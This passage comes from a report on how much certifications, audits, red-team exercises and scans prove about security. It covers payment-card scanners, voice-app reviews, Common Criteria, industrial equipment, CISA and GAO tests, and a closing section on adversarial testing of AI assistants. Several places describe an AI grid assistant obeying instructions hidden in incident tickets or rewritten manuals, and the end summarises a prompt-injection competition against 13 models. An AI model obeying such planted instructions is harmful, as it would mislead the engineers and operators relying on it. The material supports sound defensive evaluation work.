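Limits on a study's conclusions may achieve nothing if they appear only in the body, because many people read only the title and abstract, and journalists may shorten those further. Manski lists "media overreach", meaning premature or exaggerated public reporting, among the causes of false certainty. He also blames incentives, because scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple answers.

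The abstract of the Australian interview study of shadow AI slightly overstates the evidence. It says the findings "demonstrate" that unapproved AI creates unmanaged risks, and that these call current security and compliance rules into question. But Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues relied on self-reports, as they acknowledge in the limitations section, and found no major incidents, so "suggest" would have been a better verb. The abstract does mention that the evidence comes from interviews at 27 organisations, so readers can allow for that, but anyone who quotes only the final sentence will leave it out.

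Careful wording within a sentence doesn't always prevent misreading either. In March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of *reported* COVID-19 cases had died. Since many infections went unreported, 3.4% was an upper limit on the share of all infected people who die, provided that the count of deaths was accurate. But as Manski and Molinari explain, it was tempting to read the figure as that share itself, despite the word "reported". In the same way, people may well read "80% of operators report compliance" as "80% of operators comply".

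The objection is therefore right about limitations that appear only near the end of a paper, and partly right about a single qualifying word. It is safer to put a number and its assumptions in the same sentence of the abstract, because anyone who quotes the number alone then has to cut the sentence. Ghanem and Al-Bander do this with their figure of 5.9% for the faults that an internal audit would find and report, giving the two assumed values that produce it in the same sentence.

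The invented survey could be titled "Eighty of 100 operators say they check their AI's documents, but nobody has tested them". Its abstract could give the range of 20 to 64 and the assumed rate of false attestations. Before publishing, the author can show a colleague only the title and abstract and ask what the study found. If the colleague replies that 80 operators are protected, the author needs to rewrite the abstract rather than lengthen the limitations section.

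## Certificates and assessors put to the test

Whether "certified" means "secure", as many readers will assume, depends on what the certifier examined and how often certifiers miss faults. Researchers have studied this by giving certifiers systems with known faults and by looking for faults in products that already held certificates.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate can cover a product, an organisation or a management process. Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, certifies one version of a product in a fixed configuration. The maker writes down what the product is and which requirements it meets, and an accredited laboratory checks the product against that document. The payment-card industry instead certifies organisations that handle card data, such as online shops.

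The maker's document also sets out the conditions of use, which can exclude the most likely attacks. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera that was evaluated on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface.

Every certificate also reflects conditions on a single date. Like any evaluation, a product certificate for the grid operator's AI assistant goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. A certificate for the vendor's management process would remain valid because it does not depend on a particular model.

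ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers management processes for AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and review the results. The organisation may leave out some of the controls listed in the standard if it justifies the omission. One listed control is to define and document how the organisation tests its AI systems. A certifier can confirm, without attacking the AI system, that such a procedure exists and that staff follow it. The standard sets no pass mark for resisting prompt injection or any other attack.

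ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including requirements on auditors' competence in AI and the time an audit should take. These requirements may well improve the audits, but auditors still examine only the management process.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is good evidence that a policy exists and some evidence that the organisation has installed controls. A vendor could follow its process faithfully, test its assistant against last year's attacks, record the pass and keep its certificate. The assistant might still obey an instruction an attacker had hidden in an incident ticket.

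### A shop with 35 known weaknesses

Shops that accept payment cards must comply with the card industry's security standard. Most fill in a questionnaire and pay a scanning company to probe their website from outside every quarter. Only shops that process many transactions need an on-site audit.

To test the scans, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 known weaknesses. The scanners' scope covered 29 of them, and industry rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The other six of the 35, such as storing card numbers unencrypted, could not be seen from outside.

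The team ordered scans from six services, four of which the industry's council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the service insisted on, then ordered another, until the service certified the shop.

| Scanner | Approved by the council? | Price | Weaknesses found (of 29) | Fixed before the shop passed | Found but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 21 | 0 |
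| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have the same results because Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's technology, at about a sixth of the price.

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious weaknesses. Even Scanner 2 certified it with seven weaknesses remaining that the rules required the shop to fix. All six missed that the shop sent login details unencrypted, and they missed two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a login form. Scanner 2 reported an SQL injection flaw elsewhere that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get its certificate.

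All six services saw that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Four of them certified the shop with the database still open.

Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Scanners 1 and 4 sent the most and still missed 12 of the 29 weaknesses. The number of tests an assessor ran is therefore a poor guide to how many weaknesses the assessor found.

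According to the abstract, none of the six services fully complied with the council's guidelines, but according to the body of the paper, only five fell short. Either way, all six certified a shop that should have failed. The team chose the services partly by price and reputation, so the results don't give an average for the industry. They do show that a site can pass a scan, even by an approved scanner, and still have serious weaknesses.

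Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 live websites that take card payments. To avoid disrupting them, they wrote a gentler tool that looks for only 17 of the weaknesses. It found at least one weakness that should have disqualified the site on 86% of them, and two or more on 43%. The most common, found on 63% of sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from other websites. More alarming faults were rarer. Of the sites tested, 14% sent sensitive information unencrypted, 5% exposed their database to the internet, and none used a default database password.

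The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not confirm it. Some of the shops may have had no valid certificate, so the 86% is not a measured failure rate for certified sites. Missing certificates would point to banks not enforcing the requirement rather than to poor scanners.

The certificates also depend heavily on self-report. The longest questionnaire for shops has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31. If a small shop needs no on-site audit, its answers to the other 309 are only self-reported.

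The same method would work well for testing AI certifiers, although the miss rates don't carry over because AI systems have different weaknesses. Researchers could build an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in documents, give it broader tool permissions than it needs, and apply for a certificate.

### Apps that broke the rules on purpose

Certifiers of voice-assistant apps have already faced a similar test. Amazon and Google review apps that outside developers write for their assistants, and reject those that break their rules. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 615 apps between April 2019 and July 2020. Each was built to break one of 55 rules on content and privacy, for instance by collecting personal information from children.

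| Platform | Type of app | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | General | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon | Children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google | General | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google | Children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 apps at the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, but certified them after the team revised them without removing the violations. The team removed the forbidden content as soon as each app passed, and usage data indicated that no real users had come across it.

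Amazon's reviewers relied heavily on what developers said about their own apps, so certification added little to the developers' own attestations. A developer who admitted a violation on the submission form was rejected, while one who denied it would probably pass. One children's app asked for the user's full name, although its form said that it collected no personal information. Cheng and colleagues saw in the app's database that someone had entered full names during the review, but Amazon still certified the app.

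The reviews were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected one app twice, for different reasons, then certified it on the third attempt with the offending content unchanged. A single certification may partly reflect which reviewer handled the app.

Developers could also change an app after certification without a new review, because its code ran on their own servers. The vendor of the grid operator's assistant could do the same if it hosts the model.

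These reviews were much less thorough than a security certification. The reviewers had no access to the code and usually heard fewer than three of an app's responses. Amazon told the researchers that it had since added checks, so the figures may not describe its current process. Users expected the reviews to catch more than they did. In a survey of 203 people, 71% of Amazon users and 90% of Google users thought the company would definitely or probably detect inappropriate content.

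### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a scanning company might earn more by being less strict, because shops that keep failing may take their business elsewhere. Janovsky and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in Common Criteria, where makers pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Neither study measured how much difference this makes.

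A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did, for pollution. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new arrangement had four parts:

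- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants outside the scheme reported paying their auditors about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

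Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

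Under the old system, auditors needed qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Such rules evidently don't guarantee honest audits when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. The average fee was lower than the estimated cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. A regulator could start checking whether an AI audit was genuine by comparing its price with the cost of the work.

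Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They do offer weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The trial makes it more plausible that payment by the audited party distorts security assessments, but the 80% figure can't be applied to them. Many pollution auditors reported false numbers even though they could measure emissions with standard methods. An honest security assessor may still miss a weakness, and changing who pays would not help if the assessor lacks the necessary skill. Plants also had a reason to clean up, because the regulator imposed its harshest penalties on those that greatly exceeded the limits. An honest report about an insecure AI assistant might change nothing if no regulator acts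 on it.

Repeat checks would be the easiest part of the scheme for regulators to copy. A second team could reassess a random fifth of certified AI systems without telling the original assessors in advance which ones. No instrument measures the security of an AI system, so the two teams might disagree without either being wrong. Regulators could reduce this problem by occasionally giving assessors a system with planted weaknesses, as Rahaman and colleagues did. Randomly assigning assessors would be harder because it requires enough qualified assessors to choose from, and Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year.

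### Certified equipment with elementary flaws

Products can also be tested after they are certified. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, took apart the software of 45 families of operational technology products from ten large vendors. They found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family and reported 53 in all. Typical faults were built-in passwords, passwords sent in readable form, and commands that a device would accept from anyone. About 78% of the devices whose update mechanism they examined did not use cryptographic signatures to verify that new firmware was genuine.

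According to the study, 74% of the products held at least one security certificate. Wetzels and colleagues blame this partly on functional testing, in which an assessor confirms that a security feature exists but doesn't try to defeat it. On some products, for example, only the engineering software on the engineer's computer checks the password, and the controller itself accepts the right commands from anyone. An assessor who saw that the software requires a password would record that the product has authentication, although an attacker could bypass the software.

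The paper also reports that the agreed scope of an assessment often leaves out the vendor's own communication protocols. An assessor without the source code would have to work out how such a protocol operates, which takes a long time. The paper does not report, for each flaw, whether the affected part was within a certificate's scope. Some certificates also offered little assurance. The lowest level of one widely used family of standards covers only unintentional misuse, so a determined attacker could succeed without contradicting a certificate at that level.

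This study provides one of the two numbers needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for the claim that a product has no trivial vulnerability. Of the products that had one, 74% were certified. The other number, the share of sound products that are certified, is unknown because the study found no sound products. It can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Even at that maximum, a certificate would be slightly weaker evidence than the attestation in the invented example, which had a ratio of 1.4.

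The 74% may be too high for flawed products in general. The researchers chose equipment that was common among customers of Forescout, a security company where two of them work, and popular products may be more likely to be certified. If only 40% of all flawed products held a certificate, the ratio could be as high as 2.5. Vendors also contested some of the findings. The team withdrew or changed fewer than five reports as a result, but never reached agreement on 11 to 14 others.

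None of the 45 product families was an AI system, but functional testing could mislead a certifier of AI in the same way. If a certifier asks the grid operator's assistant to reveal a password and it refuses, the certifier has confirmed that it can refuse, but not that it will still refuse when an attacker rephrases the request or hides it in a document.

### Common Criteria certificates and known vulnerabilities

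Janovsky and colleagues took a broader but shallower approach, collecting 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 of them active) and writing software to match them with a US government database of known vulnerabilities. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so these assessors had far more time than a website scanner.

The software linked 362 certified products, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. This is probably an underestimate, because only 684 certificates matched any product in the database. About half of those had a vulnerability, but that proportion can't be applied to all certified products, since a product may be more likely to have an entry if someone has reported a flaw in it. When the team checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

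A valid certificate is weak evidence that no one has since found a flaw in the product. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability, so makers apparently ended most of them early for other reasons. Of 25 official updates examined for certificates of products that had become vulnerable, several stated that a flaw was outside the certificate's scope, with the reasons given in a confidential report. Another stated that a vulnerable feature was off by default and that the instructions now told customers to keep it off.

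A system built from certified parts can also be insecure. One certified smartcard used a certified cryptographic library that offered both secure functions and faster ones. According to the library's documentation, the fast functions had no protection against certain attacks that exploit physical traces such as power use. The card's makers probably called the fast functions by mistake, and researchers found that an attacker could recover the card's secret keys by timing its operations. An operator could make the same kind of mistake when connecting a model, a document store and a network that are each certified.

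### What the data can say in defence of certification

Defenders of certification can accept these findings and still argue that it does some good, for example because it may keep out worse products. The payment-card experiment partly supports this, because the researchers had to fix between 3 and 21 weaknesses before each scanner passed the shop. Google also rejected most of the rule-breaking voice apps.

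These experiments can't show whether certified products on the market are safer than uncertified ones. Cheng and colleagues found 31 rule-breaking apps among 755 children's apps in Amazon's store and one among 114 in Google's, where reviews were stricter, but the two samples weren't comparable. They tested every children's app in Google's store, while from Amazon's they picked apps with low ratings or a privacy policy, which were more likely to cause trouble. Wetzels and colleagues examined both certified and uncertified equipment and found trivial flaws in all of it, but did not publish how the number or severity of flaws differed between the two groups.

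The Common Criteria study covers only certified products, so it compares stricter evaluations with looser ones. Products that had passed stricter evaluations tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. For six of the nine requirements the team examined, the correlation between strictness and severity was between −0.24 and −0.35. The paper calls this relationship strong, but "modest" would be more accurate, since even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranks. Strictness was almost unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities. The evaluations may not have caused the lower severity, because a maker that pays for a stricter one may also build better products.

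Another defence is that a flaw discovered later doesn't show that the assessor was careless, because nobody may have known how to look for it at the time. Disclosure dates can partly test this. Of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products, 59% became public after certification, and assessors may have had no fair chance of finding some of these. The other 41% were already public, but that doesn't prove negligence, as the certified version may have included a fix. It is harder to excuse one case in which a maker released an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

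This defence fails for the shop and the voice apps, because the researchers had planted the faults before the assessments began. It is also weak for much of the industrial equipment, where built-in passwords and unprotected commands were familiar problems long before 2023. The assessors of that equipment may still have worked carefully within a scope that excluded the faulty parts, in which case the certificate was accurate and the buyer misread what it covered.

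Finally, certified products may have more known flaws because more people examine them. Governments and banks buy them, and researchers gain more attention by breaking something that was supposed to be secure. This matters for any study that counts reported vulnerabilities. There is weak evidence of it in the Common Criteria data, where products whose makers had committed to stronger procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities (a correlation of 0.06), probably because good procedures help uncover existing flaws.

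Janovsky and colleagues report finding no positive associations, but they used a one-sided test for negative ones. The test gave a p-value of 0.994, so a test in the other direction would have given about 0.006, which is significant by their own standard. If stricter evaluations also attract more scrutiny, the extra reports of flaws could hide a real reduction in their number.

Extra scrutiny can't explain the results for the scanners, because they were all tested on the same shop. To rule it out for products, researchers would have to give certified and uncertified products to the same testers for the same number of hours, without telling the testers which products were certified. None of these studies did that. Such a test would be feasible for AI assistants, since a tester can attack one through its ordinary interface without knowing whether its vendor holds a certificate.

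## Live security tests of infrastructure

Certifiers usually examine a product or a set of records. In a live test, testers attack an organisation while it is operating, so they can find mistakes by staff and faults in how its products fit together. The test also shows what an attacker could do with a weakness, which is hard to judge from a list of missing controls.

### From agreement to retest

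Suppose the grid operator hires an outside team to run a penetration test that includes its AI assistant. Published methods divide the work differently. Orleans-Bosomtwe (2024), in *Critical Infrastructure Security*, a short review of 13 papers, notes that a NIST guide has four stages and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard has seven. In practice the work usually goes like this:

1. Agreement. The operator and the testers write down which systems the testers may attack, on which dates and from what starting point. They also list forbidden actions and the person to call if something breaks. The operator signs a permission, without which the attack could be a crime.
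2. Exploration. The testers map the systems in scope and look for weaknesses.
3. Attack. They try to use the weaknesses and see how far this gets them. They log the time of every action so that the operator can tell their work from a real intruder's.
4. Report. For each weakness, they give the evidence, the steps to reproduce it, its severity and a suggested fix. A good report also lists what they tried without success and what they had no time to try.
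5. Retest. Once the operator says it has fixed the problems, the testers repeat the attacks that worked.

NIST's four stages end with the report, so an operator may have to order the retest separately.

A red-team exercise starts with a similar agreement, but only a few people inside the organisation, called trusted agents, know about it. The team pursues a goal, such as reaching the system that schedules maintenance, and tries to go unnoticed. When defenders find something suspicious, the trusted agents can tell them whether it belongs to the exercise. The main record is a timeline of what the attackers did and when the defenders noticed and responded. A team that reaches its goal by one route may never look at the others, so its report is not a full list of weaknesses.

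### What CISA's red team found

CISA's red team tests the security of infrastructure organisations at their request, and the agency occasionally publishes an account without naming the organisation. The first account, CISA (2023), describes a test of a large infrastructure organisation with a "mature cyber posture". The team moved between several of the organisation's sites and reached systems next to its most sensitive business systems. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time to carry it out. According to CISA, the organisation detected none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

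In early 2023 the team also tested a federal agency. CISA calls this type of test a "no-notice, long-term simulation" of hackers working for a foreign state. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody noticed the breach for five months. The team told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched device it had used to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available update.

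The next table includes these two tests and three later ones:

| Organisation | Account published | How far the team got | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure organisation | February 2023 | Several sites, and systems next to sensitive ones | Nothing |
| Federal agency | July 2024 | Control of logins across the network | Nothing for five months |
| Infrastructure organisation | November 2024 | Control of logins, some sensitive systems and an operator's screen | Much of the activity on Linux servers, after a warning from CISA; little on Windows |
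| Government organisation | August 2026 | Control of logins, sensitive systems and cloud accounts | Alerts arrived, but nobody acted on them |
| Water utility | August 2026 | The same, and a server at the edge of the control network, after insiders had given the team access | The first intrusion, within minutes, and the one at the edge of the control network |

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a test that lasted about three months. The team started with no knowledge of the organisation's technology and sent tailored emails to 13 people. One recipient opened two malicious files, but a security product the team did not know about blocked them and raised an alert, which nobody read.

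The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing computers and found a web shell, a program that lets an intruder run commands on a server. An outsider had probably left it there during an earlier programme in which the organisation invited people to look for flaws, giving later attackers a way in.

The organisation's security staff had known about the outdated software on that server and had warned management, which accepted the risk. They later put a firewall in front of the software but set it to monitor attacks without blocking them. The organisation could have truthfully reported on a questionnaire that the server had a firewall.

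About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled a server that manages logins for the organisation's Windows computers. From there, the team reached several sensitive systems, including a database of readings from operational equipment that the organisation used on dashboards and in its decisions. The team also opened an operator's screen for monitoring alarms, but found no route to the network that held the OT devices.

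This access would have been enough to attack an AI assistant. CISA reports that the team could corrupt data derived from OT devices, so an assistant that relied on the same database could have received false readings. The team could also change any file on a shared drive used by hundreds of people. If the grid operator kept its engineering manuals on such a drive, an intruder could rewrite the manuals its assistant retrieves.

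The defenders' performance is harder to judge. CISA reported the web shell as soon as the team had used it, because real attackers could have used it too, and this warning prompted the defenders to start searching. They declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks they cut the team's access back to four computers. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would stop blocking and only watch. The exercise therefore can't show whether the defenders would have found the team without CISA's warning, or how far the team would have got if the defenders had kept blocking it.

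In a second phase, the team staged 13 events to provoke a response. These are some of them:

| Staged event | Response |
|---|---|
| Send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network | Something, probably a proxy server, blocked the first attempt. The data got out in smaller pieces, and hours later the organisation cut off the computer involved. |
| Create accounts with full administrator rights | None, because the relevant alert was switched off. It worked when the team repeated the event with the alert on. |
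| Lock several administrators out of their accounts | The accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically. No person was seen to respond. |
| Connect a login server directly to an outside computer | None identified |
| Run simulated ransomware on workstations | Two of nine users reported it, and staff then identified every affected computer. |

CISA calls these responses the organisation's "reported reactions". The team could not see everything the defenders did and had no neutral referees to help assess it. A live test can therefore still depend partly on self-report, especially about what the defenders noticed.

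The test also found strengths. The team failed to crack any of the 115 service account passwords it targeted, which is better evidence that the organisation's password rules work than the written rules would be.

### Two organisations, one method

The two tests that CISA published in August 2026 ran at the same time and used nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). At the government organisation, the team read emails at the security operations centre and saw that no one responded to alerts about its own activity. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that thousands of false alarms had obscured these alerts.

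The live test at the water utility directly measured how long defenders took to respond. Three people clicked on a malicious link, and defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Thapa and colleagues want operators to measure this delay for AI incidents too.

The test then continued under "assume breach", in which trusted agents gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the first intrusion. With that access, the team gained full control of the network and reached every employee's cloud email. Defenders detected the team again at a server on the edge of the control network and isolated that server.

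Starks's headline that the water sector "passes" is therefore fair about detection but too favourable about the cloud accounts. It also generalises from one utility to the whole sector. WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looks like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. This is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations can't separate these causes from other differences between them.

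### Officials who trusted their controls

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared officials' confidence in their systems' security with the results of test attacks in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Its auditors read reports of security tests conducted from 2012 to 2017 on selected US weapon systems and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes.

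Nearly all the major weapons under development that the Department of Defense tested in those years had vulnerabilities that could threaten their missions. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team went unnoticed although it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. One system's intrusion detector correctly flagged the testers, but it was always showing red, so its operators had stopped paying attention.

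Many officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment. Officials at one agency had no test results to support this and instead listed the controls they had installed. The test reports show that a system can have such controls and still be insecure. One system limited what each user could do, but it sent passwords internally without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

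Some officials whose systems had been tested dismissed the results as unrealistic, because the testers were given more information and access than an attacker would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for limits on time and money that real attackers don't share. This reply is convincing for a foreign state that can spend years on a target but less so for a casual attacker, so a report should state which kind of attacker the test imitates.

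Comparing one test with the next may be the most useful way to judge self-reports. In one case, a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had implemented it, and they blamed a contractor's error. An operator can sincerely but wrongly believe that it has fixed a problem, which is a good reason to require a retest before accepting its claim.

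GAO's findings can't be used to calculate how often confident officials were wrong. GAO withheld the programmes' names for security reasons, so readers can't match an official's belief to the test of that official's system. It also chose the nine programmes deliberately and warns that they don't represent all the others.

Military systems are only partly comparable to infrastructure. Weapons use many of the same firewalls and commercial programs as civilian systems, and most weapons also control something physical. But the tested weapons were still under development, so testers could attack them without disrupting essential services, and the makers could fix faults before the weapons were in use. A utility has to protect equipment that it already depends on, some of it decades old. The Department of Defense has also required realistic cyber testing of major weapons since 2014, whereas CISA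 tests infrastructure only on request.

In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the programmes it examined had done or planned more security testing during development than earlier programmes had. But the contracts for three of the five programmes contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them.

### Why operational technology is hard to test

Infrastructure operators have good reasons to restrict live tests. Their plants run continuously, so they may have to wait months for a maintenance period to switch anything off safely. Even a harmless-looking test can disturb old equipment.

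Security tests often begin with a network scan, which sends a message to every address to see what replies. Modern office computers normally handle unexpected messages without trouble, but an old industrial controller with little memory and simple network software not designed for them may freeze or restart. If the controller is regulating pressure or temperature at the time, the fault can have physical effects.

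NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes three accidents of this kind:

- During a simple scan of a network that controlled robotic arms about three metres long, one arm that had been on standby swung through 180 degrees.
- A scan meant to list the devices in a chip factory made a control system hang and ruined silicon wafers worth $50,000.
- A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part that was connected to the control system, which locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

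These accidents show what can go wrong but not how often, since nobody would record the thousands of scans that caused no trouble. The gas utility's case also shows why the written scope matters for safety. The agreement covered the office network, but the testers could reach the control system from there.

Newer systems can be fragile too. GAO describes weapons that partly shut down when testers merely scanned them, and one test that had to stop for safety reasons. Defence can also be disruptive. To contain CISA's team fully, the infrastructure organisation in the 2024 account would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of systems depended on.

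As a result, testers often know least about the equipment whose failure would do the most harm. They may attack the office network freely, stop at the boundary of the control network and report that they found no way across. Such a report does not show what would happen if someone crossed that boundary, for example through a vendor's maintenance connection that was outside the test's scope.

### Substitutes for attacking the plant

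Testers can avoid most of these dangers by attacking something other than the working plant, but every substitute leaves something out:

| Substitute | What testers can do with it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replica test bench: real controllers in a laboratory | Crash devices and send dangerous commands | The plant's exact settings, its mix of old equipment, its outside connections and its staff |
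| Simulation: a software model of the plant and network | Try thousands of scenarios, including blackouts | Flaws in real devices that the modellers did not know about or left out |
| Offline copy: duplicates of the operator's own servers, settings and documents | Attack the configuration that the operator actually uses | Changes made since the copy, links to other organisations, and the reactions of people at work |
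| Passive outside scan: a survey of what is visible from the internet | Compare many operators without disturbing them | Everything behind the outer defences, and proof that an attacker could use a weakness |

A test bench can reveal faults that a simulation would miss, because it contains real devices. In one study that Orleans-Bosomtwe reviews, researchers found vulnerabilities by experimenting on commercial control equipment. They also used the physical behaviour of the controlled process to recognise false measurements. But a bench built from new controllers with factory settings would give little information about a plant where engineers have been adjusting the settings for twenty years.

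Leaving out a system's connections can limit a test as much as leaving out devices. One weapons test that GAO reviewed took place in a laboratory, so the team had to simulate the system's external communications. In another case, the system relied on a contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack, though a real attacker could have started there.

Testing an offline copy should work better for the grid operator's AI assistant than for a controller. Testers can attack a copy of the assistant without physical danger if they first disconnect any tools that act on the grid. The vendor may have to supply the copy, and the operator would need to confirm that it uses the same model, settings and permissions as the working version.

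The copy doesn't include the engineer who has to decide whether to follow the advice. The operator could partly make up for this by showing engineers a bad recommendation that testers had obtained from the copy, during a simulated storm in a control-room training simulator. The engineers' responses would provide evidence about human approval that neither the software test nor a written policy can.

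### A scan of 1,062 water systems

A passive scan examines real systems from outside without attacking them. EPA OIG used this method in October 2024 to assess the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking-water systems, which together served over 193 million people (*Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems*, 2024).

It found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities visible from outside at 97 systems, about 9% of the systems, which served about 26.6 million people. Another 211 systems, about 20%, had medium-risk or low-risk ones and served over 82.7 million people.

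These percentages could overstate or understate real weakness. Nobody tried to exploit what the scan found, so some of the 97 systems may have had another safeguard that would have stopped an attacker. An outside scan can also misread a program's version or attribute an address to the wrong organisation. But it can't detect shared logins or former employees' accounts, which EPA's inspectors found when they visited water systems. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure, though a scan that finds problems is a good reason to look more closely.

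The scan's main advantage over a red-team exercise is its coverage. It required no staff time from the utilities and did not depend on their volunteering, so it could include those that would never have asked for a test. It also relied less on self-report, because it could count weaknesses that utilities did not know about or would not admit.

Attacks in the summer of 2026 showed that equipment visible from the internet is a real danger. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states had told the FBI about incidents since 27 July. Attackers reached internet-exposed controllers and changed their addresses and passwords, which locked operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. EPA could test how well passive scans predict such attacks by checking whether an earlier scan had found exposed equipment more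 often at the affected systems than at similar unaffected ones.

This kind of scan would probably miss the grid operator's assistant if staff could use it only from inside the network. It might detect an exposed login page for the assistant, but not a false instruction in an incident ticket.

### Scope, time and volunteers

How much a clean result proves depends first on which attacks the agreement allowed. In CISA's 2024 account, the team's emails failed to get it into the network. If the agreement had covered only email attacks, the report would have been favourable even though another server had an open web shell.

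The time testers have matters just as much. One team whose report GAO reviewed had only 41 hours with a weapon system, and the Pentagon's testing office observed that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities. If a report states how many hours the testers worked, readers can compare that with the time a likely attacker would have. Readers also need to know how skilled the testers were. Most of the weapons tests used basic to moderate techniques, so a test that found nothing would have been weak evidence that the system could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

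Systems also change after a test. GAO warns that each finding applies to a particular date and that a programme may have fixed a vulnerability before the weapon entered service. New faults can appear in the same period. For an AI assistant, new documents in its store may alone make an old result misleading, even if the model stays the same.

CISA tests infrastructure organisations at their own request, and this is the hardest limitation to correct for. Those that ask may take security more seriously than others, in which case the typical organisation is worse than the published results suggest. But some may ask because they already suspect a problem. CISA also publishes few of its tests, and it may prefer those with clear lessons. We therefore can't estimate from the five accounts what share of infrastructure organisations would notice an intruder.

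In the 2024 account, CISA writes that gaining access to the system that manages Windows logins is "not unusual" in most of its tests, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively are rare. If CISA also published how many organisations it has tested and how many detected the team without help, readers could judge how typical the published cases are, though only among organisations that had agreed to a test.

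## Adversarial evaluation of AI systems

A penetration test of an AI assistant can follow the same contract and timetable as a test of an office network, but the testers have to interpret the results differently because language models behave less predictably than most software and receive instructions and data through the same channel.

### How testing an AI assistant differs

An attack on a language model may work on one run and fail on the next because the model usually picks its words partly at random, whereas a tester who gets past a login page can usually do it again by repeating the same steps. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition to attack 13 models. When they re-ran successful attacks, many did not work reliably even on the model they had originally fooled. For the two most resistant model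 families, at least half of the attacks worked again.

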